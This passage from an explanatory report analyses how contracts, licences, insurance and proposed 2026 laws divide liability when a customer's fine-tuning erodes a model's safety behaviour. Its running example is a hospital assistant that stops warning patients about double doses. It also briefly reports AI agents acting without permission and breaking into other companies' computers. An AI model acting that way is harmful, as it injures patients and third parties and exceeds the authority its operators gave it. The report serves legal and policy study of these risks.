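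A customer of these services cannot take its fine-tuned model elsewhere. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, the customer owns its inputs and the model's answers but gets only a limited right to use the service. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, records the same wording in a version dated January 2026. On the most natural reading, the fine-tuned weights belong to the service. ConductAtlas also reports that OpenAI does not share these weights with other customers and keeps the training files until the customer deletes them. Microsoft and Amazon likewise reserve a tuned model for the customer that trained it.

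The agreement makes the customer solely responsible for how it uses the answers and for checking that they are accurate and suitable. OpenAI guarantees only that the service will match its documentation in all material respects. A model that no longer gives patients warnings about double doses might still meet that standard. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, a term OpenAI would probably cite if a hospital complained.

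OpenAI promises to pay its customers' losses from claims that the service or its answers infringe someone's intellectual property. This indemnity doesn't cover injury, bad advice or discrimination, which are the likelier results of safety drift.

Fine-tuning alone does not cancel OpenAI's indemnity for the model's answers. The customer loses that indemnity if it trains on files it had no right to use, ignores or disables OpenAI's safety features, or combines the answers with other companies' products. The last condition could exclude answers used with a lot of ordinary business software. The indemnity for the service excludes claims that arise from the customer's content or from changes made by anyone other than OpenAI. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer supplies the data and OpenAI's computers change the weights, so the customer and OpenAI could disagree about who made the change.

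In the terms they published in 2025, Microsoft and Amazon limited their indemnities to intellectual property claims. Microsoft required the customer to have sufficient rights to any data it used to customise the model, and to test its product and keep the results. Amazon excluded infringement that would not have happened without the customer's fine-tuning. To apply that exclusion, someone would have to compare the original and fine-tuned models. These terms change often, so a firm needs the text in force when it signs.

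### How the terms divide a loss

The customer indemnifies OpenAI more broadly than OpenAI indemnifies the customer. Under the 2025 agreement, the customer must cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims related to the customer's application or content, whatever the kind of harm. The agreement limits each side's total liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, but this limit doesn't apply to indemnities.

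Suppose the hospital group had used OpenAI's hosted service and paid €60,000 for it over the past year. If the patient recovered the €400,000 she claims from the group, OpenAI's indemnity would not apply, because her claim does not concern intellectual property. The group could argue that the service did not match its documentation, but even if it won, the agreement would normally limit its recovery to the €60,000 it had paid. It might recover nothing, because the agreement also excludes most indirect losses.

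If she recovers the €400,000 from OpenAI instead, OpenAI can ask the group to repay all of it, plus legal fees. The group bears between 85% and 100% of the loss whichever company she sues. Its main way to avoid this is to prove that OpenAI was grossly negligent or committed wilful misconduct, which removes the limit.

None of this reduces the patient's compensation. A contract generally binds only the parties to it, and she never agreed to OpenAI's terms. She can sue any company that is legally liable to her, and the contract determines only who reimburses whom afterwards. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a disclaimer in the hospital group's app would not limit her right to sue either.

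An indemnity is also worth only as much as the firm that gave it can pay. If a small start-up had built the assistant and then gone bankrupt, and OpenAI was liable to the patient, OpenAI would have to pay her itself and would have little chance of getting the money back.

The Directive specifically allows a manufacturer to waive its right to recover a loss from the maker of a defective software component if that maker is a micro or small enterprise. It has no such provision for large developers, so the effect of their contracts depends on national law.

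### Licences for open-weight models

A firm that downloads a model has a licence but usually no supplier to turn to. Cooley warns that a company running such a model itself may have no indemnity for infringing, harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory answers. The company also takes on legal duties that a host might otherwise help with, such as meeting breach-notification rules.

The Apache License 2.0, a permissive open-source licence that many model developers use, lets the firm modify the model, sell the result and keep its changes private, provided that it preserves certain notices when it distributes copies. In return, the firm accepts the model "as is" and must decide for itself whether the model is suitable. If the firm gives its customers a warranty, it does so on its own behalf and must protect the model's contributors from any resulting claims.

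Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, the model family used in several of the fine-tuning experiments, has more conditions. The firm owns the changes it makes, but Meta's acceptable use policy still applies to the fine-tuned version. That policy prohibits the unlicensed practice of medicine, law and other professions, and requires the firm to tell users about any known dangers of its system. If a firm's tests show that fine-tuning made the model less cautious and the firm doesn't tell users, it could breach the licence, and Meta can end the licence for a breach.

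| | OpenAI's hosted service | Apache License 2.0 | Llama 3.1 licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's rights in the tuned model | Use through the service only | Can keep and sell it | Owns its changes |
| Claims the supplier covers | Intellectual property | None | None |
| Claims the firm covers for the supplier | Those about its application or data | Those caused by its own warranties | Any arising from its use of the model |
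| Restrictions on use | OpenAI's policies | None specific to AI | Meta's acceptable use policy |

A firm may change how it uses a model after checking the licence, and Cooley notes that a tool for staff may carry different obligations from a product for customers. Some licences prohibit using a model or its answers to improve a competing model, which could affect a firm that generates training examples with one model to fine-tune another. Some Creative Commons licences on training data require anyone who builds on a work to share the result on the same terms, though it is unsettled whether a trained model counts as such a result.

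A hospital that downloads a medical model someone else has fine-tuned needs to check the original developer's licence as well as the fine-tuner's. Cooley advises tracing the history of such a model's weights as far as possible. This can be hard because few makers of published models disclose even their training data.

### What NVIDIA and Microsoft advise

Suppliers of open-weight models increasingly tell firms how to manage the risks those firms have taken on. In October 2026, NVIDIA and Microsoft published *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*. Scovetta (2026) describes it in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* as a shared classification of risks, with ways to test for and control them. Other companies, including Cisco, have contributed to a related set of tests, Model Risk Bench.

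NVIDIA expects companies to choose a model, assess its abilities and risks, add protections through training where needed, and then assess it again, according to IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026), a Chinese news report. This order suits a customising firm well. NVIDIA's *Can You Audit an AI Model for Security Vulnerabilities?* (2026) adds that an audit should cover the fine-tuning data, where available, and the model's behaviour under adversarial tests. NVIDIA sells computing for this work, but the experimental evidence supports its advice.

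Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) reports that some of the listed risks had no public test, so Scale wrote its own. In its test for overreliance, where people trust a model more than they should, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning pointed out missing facts 86% of the time with reasoning on and 37% with it off. A supplier could truthfully quote the 86% figure to a hospital that plans to run the model with reasoning off.

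The guidance is voluntary and does not make NVIDIA or Microsoft liable for a firm's model. In court, an injured customer could still cite it as evidence of what a reasonable firm would have done, and a firm that followed it could cite it in its defence.

### Insurance exclusions and cover for model failure

Many ordinary insurance policies do not mention AI, so if a contract leaves a firm with a loss from a fine-tuned model, whether its insurer pays depends on the policy's general wording. A hospital's malpractice policy, for example, might cover a patient's injury if the insurer accepts that the model was part of the patient's care.

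Some insurers now explicitly exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI, while a narrower one keeps cover for bodily injury and property damage. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies. It excludes claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI, so it applies whether the original model or the fine-tuning was at fault.

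Technology liability and cyber policies often exclude bodily injury because general liability insurance traditionally covers it. If the firm's general liability policy now has the broad AI exclusion, the patient's claim could fall outside all three policies.

Munich Re has sold specialist insurance for AI performance since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy that covers losses when a model performs worse than expected, backed by underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market. These insurers assess a model before they cover it, which gives a firm an external reason to test its model.

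For a firm that fine-tunes, it matters which version of the model the insurer uses as the baseline. Suppose the original model answers 95% of dosing questions safely and the fine-tuned one answers 80%. If the insurer measures performance after fine-tuning, the baseline is 80%, and the insurer pays only if performance falls below that. If the insurer measured the original model and the firm never disclosed the fine-tuning, the insurer may refuse to pay. The firm should tell the insurer which version it uses and ask whether retraining requires a new assessment.

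### Clauses worth negotiating

A large bank or hospital group may be able to negotiate a host's standard terms. A small firm probably can't, but it can compare hosts or pay a company to run an open-weight model for it. Cooley notes that such companies may offer support and contractual protections that a firm wouldn't get by just downloading the model.

The developer's safety evaluations of the exact version the firm will train are the most useful thing the firm can request. A summary score is of little help on its own, because the firm needs the test prompts, the judge's instructions and the settings to repeat the test on its fine-tuned model. If the developer will not release the prompts, it could agree to test that model itself and share the results.

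A host can alter the filters around a model as well as the model itself, so notice of changes matters. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI must email a customer if an update materially reduces the service's functionality, and the customer then has five business days to decide whether to terminate. An update that makes a model less cautious may not count as reducing functionality, so a firm should ask for notice of any change to the weights, filters or hidden instructions, with time to re-test before the change takes effect.

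A published notice period protects a firm less than a contract does. OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable, and at least three months for specialised variants. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI also says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, an option worth discussing before the firm signs.

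When a consultancy or host does the fine-tuning, the contract should specify who re-tests the model, what result it must achieve and what happens if it fails. A phrase such as "no material loss of safety" is likely to cause a dispute, and even a numerical limit can be ambiguous. For example, a contract might limit the rise in unsafe answers to 5 percentage points, and the test might measure a rise of 5 points with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 7.3. The model passes if only the measured rise counts, but fails if the whole interval must stay below the limit. The contract should also fix the test conditions and require a new test after each retraining.

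Cooperation after an incident depends on evidence that may soon be lost. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI deletes the customer's content within 30 days of termination, with some exceptions. Once OpenAI retires a base model, the firm may be unable to test either the original or the fine-tuned version, yet a patient in the EU can have three years or more to sue. When the firm reports an incident, it should therefore ask the host to preserve both versions and the relevant logs, and to let experts for each side test the models. Before launch, the firm should also save both models' answers to a fixed set of safety questions, which it can do without the host's agreement.

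## Arguments over how responsibility should be divided

When a fine-tuned model harms someone, standard contracts leave most of the cost with the firm that customised it, largely because developers write the contracts. Among people who want to change the law, some would hold the firm responsible, some would hold the developer responsible, and others would divide responsibility according to what each party controlled and knew.

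### The case for holding the customising firm responsible

This argument starts from the firm's choices. In the hospital example, the group picked the discharge letters and decided to let its assistant answer questions about doses. It also made the last change before the harm, and it could have found the fault by asking both versions the same dosing questions. Making the group pay for the harm would give it a reason to run that test.

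The reply is that many firms cannot do what the argument expects of them. Developers seldom publish their safety data, and customers cannot inspect or repair the weights of a model that the developer hosts. A small clinic may employ nobody who can tell a real rise in unsafe answers from random variation. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model law for US states, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026). In its opening findings, the institute objects that developers use contracts to push liability onto companies with little ability to test the AI model or avoid foreseeable harm.

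This reply works better for some failures than for others. A hospital can test its assistant with questions about missed doses without access to the weights, and its pharmacists can judge the answers better than a developer's staff could. The hospital is much less likely to suspect that fine-tuning on discharge letters has weakened the model's refusals on unrelated subjects, or to know how to restore them. The fact that the hospital made the last change is also weaker evidence of its responsibility than it seems. If almost any training data would have removed the model's caution, the weakness was there before the hospital fine-tuned it.

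### The case for holding the developer responsible

Developers have known since at least 2023 that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety training, and they can measure the effect on their own models before release. They also profit from customisation, by charging for hosted training or by giving away weights that attract customers to their other services. A developer that makes its model's safety training more resistant to fine-tuning protects every customer, whereas customers that test their own versions must each pay to do so.

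The developer can answer that it cannot foresee or inspect every use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can centrally monitor an open-weight model or recall the copies. It adds that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only make them harder to remove. A developer could still test how well its safeguards survive fine-tuning, or offer limited access before releasing the weights.

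Making developers liable for fine-tuned versions of their models might also deter open release. Suppose firms and hobbyists make 100,000 versions of a free model, and each year one in 10,000 causes €1 million of harm. A developer liable for all of that harm would owe €10 million a year for a model that may earn it nothing. It might stop publishing weights, and hospitals that need to keep patient data in-house would then have fewer models to choose from.

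The objection about foresight depends on how precisely the developer must foresee the harm. The developer could not have predicted that one hospital's letters would lead to a double dose, but it could have predicted that some customers' data would make the model less cautious. Qi and colleagues asked in a 2023 paper whether a customer's fine-tuning breaks the causal link between the developer and the harm. In negligence law, a later act is much less likely to break that link if the defendant could have foreseen it.

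### Liability for whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists often set aside the question of who deserves blame. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to act. The aim is to minimise the combined cost of precautions and the harm that still occurs.

How responsibility should be divided can depend on who holds the weights. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fine-tuned assistant has a 2% chance each year of causing €1 million of harm, which is an expected harm of €20,000 a year. In hosted fine-tuning, the developer can run its existing tests on the finished model, while the customer can only test it from outside. With an open-weight model, the developer never sees the finished version and can only strengthen the original, at a cost of €3 million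 a year, or €3,000 for each of 1,000 firms.

| Route | Precaution | Cost per firm | Harm prevented | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Developer tests and repairs the finished model | €1,000 | 75% | €5,000 | €6,000 |
| Hosted | Firm tests from outside | €8,000 | 50% | €10,000 | €18,000 |
| Open-weight | Developer strengthens the original | €3,000 | 20% | €16,000 | €19,000 |
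| Open-weight | Firm tests and repairs its own version | €8,000 | 75% | €5,000 | €13,000 |

The developer can prevent harm more cheaply than the firm in the hosted case, while the firm can do so more cheaply in the open-weight case. The open-weight result depends heavily on how well the original model's protections survive fine-tuning. If strengthening the original model prevented more than half of the harm, the developer could prevent harm more cheaply in that case too. The trials of remedies have not produced a reliable estimate of that share.

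In theory, the parties could correct a bad legal rule by contract. For example, a hosted customer that was liable for everything could pay the developer €1,000 to run the tests and avoid €15,000 in expected harm. But most customers accept standard terms, and a customer that doesn't know its model has become less safe won't think to pay for a repair.

### The case for dividing responsibility

Sometimes the cheapest solution is for both parties to act. If 10,000 firms shared the €3 million cost of strengthening the open-weight model, each would pay €300. Strengthening the model would leave €16,000 of expected harm, which the firm's own tests would cut to €4,000. Including the cost of the tests, the total would be €12,300, compared with €13,000 if the firm acted alone. A rule that put the whole cost on either party would give the other no reason to act.

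Supporters of shared responsibility also argue that one party rarely has all the control and information. The developer knows how it trained and tested the original model, and the firm knows its data and users. A developer could therefore bear more responsibility when it hosts the fine-tuning and less when it publishes the model's weights with a clear warning and a set of safety tests.

The main objection is that companies may not know their share in advance, so they may spend a lot on lawyers, and each may leave the testing to the other. The victim could also end up with nothing if the more responsible company is bankrupt. To address this, the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, like EU product liability law, would let the victim recover the whole loss from any responsible company. In dividing the loss between the companies, a court would consider how much each contributed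 to the harm and the defect, what information each had about the risks, and how close its actions were to the harm. The bill would protect the victim but do little to make each company's share predictable.

### How a weak rule on one party can lower safety

Whether a rule applies to a general AI developer or to the specialists who adapt its technology can affect how much the other party spends on safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this with a mathematical game. The game builds on *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), which modeled the same two parties without regulation.

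In the simplest version, a regulator announces minimum safety levels and the two companies agree how to split their revenue. The developer then raises safety from zero to β₀, and the specialist raises it further to β₁. Their profits are

Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue for each unit of final safety, δ is the developer's share of it, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work. Because the costs are quadratic, each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing.

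Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 units of safety, because beyond that point another unit would cost more than the 0.5 it brings in. A regulator then requires the specialist alone to deliver a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 the companies were already reaching together. The developer stops investing in safety because it knows the specialist will have to make up any shortfall.

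| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The loss of safety here is tiny, but other minimums can cause a larger one. By the same formulas, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the developer stop investing, and one just above 0.375 lowers final safety by a quarter. A minimum of 0.5 or more cannot lower safety, though in this example it leaves the specialist with no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist will lower safety whenever both companies receive part of the revenue and costs have this squared form. The range of harmful rules widens as the developer's share of revenue grows.

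Suitable rules on both companies work much better. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Each gains from the other's safety work because they share the revenue, but neither can rely on the other's promise to do more unless the law makes it enforceable.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that customers notice safety and pay for it, that each company can predict how the other will respond, and that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimum. For many fine-tuned models, the assumptions about customers and the regulator do not hold, since even careful testers struggle to measure how safe a model is.

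The model also assumes that the specialist can only add safety, but fine-tuning often removes it. If fine-tuning destroyed half of the developer's safety work in the example, the developer would invest less from the start. It would then have less to withdraw, so the largest possible loss from a weak rule would fall from a quarter to a tenth. The model therefore gives a reason to worry about rules that apply only to customising firms, but it can't be used to predict how much a particular rule would reduce safety.

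### Whether to regulate customising firms directly

Williams and colleagues similarly prefer rules on developers, but argue for them differently. Writing in March 2025 about the EU and the UK, they compare three options for handling the risks that modifications create.

Lawmakers could regulate the firms that modify models, for example by requiring them to test a modified model for new dangerous capabilities or to report risks and incidents. These rules would apply to the party that made the change, but such parties are numerous, range from individuals to large corporations, and may lack the access they need to comply. A rule for all of them could discourage useful work, so Williams and colleagues would limit any duties to the firms most likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level.

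The second option is to make developers guard against what their customers might do, for instance by building in safeguards or restricting some modifications. This keeps the number of regulated companies small. But a developer might respond by forbidding harmless changes, and if its safeguards failed, the regulator might have no power over the firm that made the modification.

Instead of introducing new regulation, governments could also publish voluntary guidance or clarify how liability law applies to firms that modify models. Williams and colleagues consider this the narrowest approach and doubt that it would be enough.

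They recommend guidance now for both developers and the firms that modify their models. If governments regulate developers, the rules should include duties to reduce the risks from modification. They also recommend that governments monitor the firms that modify models and be ready to regulate some of them. This order avoids regulating only the specialist, which backfires in Laufer and colleagues' game.

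Williams and colleagues are mainly concerned with severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The targeted duties they have in mind would probably not cover a hospital whose assistant gives bad dosing advice, so its patients would depend on medical regulation and liability law.

### The 2026 debate over strict liability

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports that interest in strict liability for developers grew in October, after a series of incidents in which AI agents acted without permission. Strict liability is attractive partly because a victim would not have to prove what happened inside a company. A developer that pays for all the harm also has a reason to consider both how carefully to train a model and how widely to release it.

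Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that American law already has a suitable category for advanced AI, the ultrahazardous activity, which remains risky even when people take care. The traditional example is blasting. The argument applies better to an agent that breaks into other companies' computers than to a hospital's assistant, because people can find and correct bad dosing advice through ordinary testing.

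The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would apply only if an AI model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. A single injured patient could not use it. For five years after releasing a model's weights, a developer would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable disasters caused by versions that other people made from it. Companies that only deploy models would be exempt. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not apply to most of the small models that firms fine-tune.

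Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could hold back open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The last is plausible because a developer that has to pay for a hospital's mistakes may prefer to sell its own medical assistant, so that it controls the data and the tests. Strict liability for developers could also give customers less reason to test the model, unless they remain liable for their own negligence, as they would under the Future of Life Institute's bill.

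Members of Congress were debating narrower proposals at the same time. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that the Republican senator Josh Hawley called at a hearing on 30 September for technology companies to be made liable for attacks by AI agents. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill under which both the developers and the operators of agents could face civil and criminal liability for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. These proposals respond to agents that cause damage on their own, rather than to a gradual loss of caution after fine-tuning.

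### Bills that treat a modifier as a developer

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Hawley introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin in September 2025, deals more directly with customisation. A company that deploys an AI system would be liable as its developer if it made a "substantial modification". The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary leaves out the bill's definition of that term, which is narrow. The change must be deliberate, must alter the system's purpose, function, design or use, and must be one that the original developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated.

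Ordinary fine-tuning would often fail that last condition, because a developer that sells hosted fine-tuning has authorised it, and one that publishes weights for businesses to adapt can reasonably anticipate it. A licence that forbids medical fine-tuning might not help the developer much if it could foresee that hospitals were likely to ignore the ban.

The hospital group could still count as a developer because the bill's definition includes anyone who designs or produces an AI system, and the group designed its own patient assistant. The rule on modification therefore matters most to a firm that buys a finished system and retrains it.

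Such a firm's liability could depend on where the original developer is. A court would have to dismiss the case against a firm that had not substantially modified or misused the system, if the developer was part of the case and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or outside the court's reach, the firm could be liable in its place. An American clinic that retrained a foreign company's system could have to pay for a fault it did not cause. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 712* (2026) would also let victims sue the deployer instead of the developer in some circumstances.

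The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill goes further in protecting customising firms. Under the bill, routine fine-tuning is not a substantial alteration, so the developer would remain the model's manufacturer even if a customer's data had removed its caution. To escape liability, the developer would have to prove that someone had changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the change caused the harm. The bill would also cancel contract terms that make a customer cover the developer's losses, such as the indemnity in OpenAI's agreement. But its definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who "controls" a frontier model, so a firm that runs its own fine-tuned version could also count as a manufacturer.

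A bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would shift responsibility away from developers. PYMNTS reports that developers who publish a model card (a description of the model) and key design specifications would receive immunity when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their products. The idea suits a tool that drafts letters for a doctor to check, but it is a poor fit for an assistant that answers patients directly, because no professional reads the answer first. If a hospital had fine-tuned the model, a doctor would also learn little about the new version from documents describing the original.

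A broader draft, the Trump America AI Act, would impose a duty on both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). This draft comes closest to shared responsibility, but courts would have to decide what each party should have foreseen. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any federal bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.
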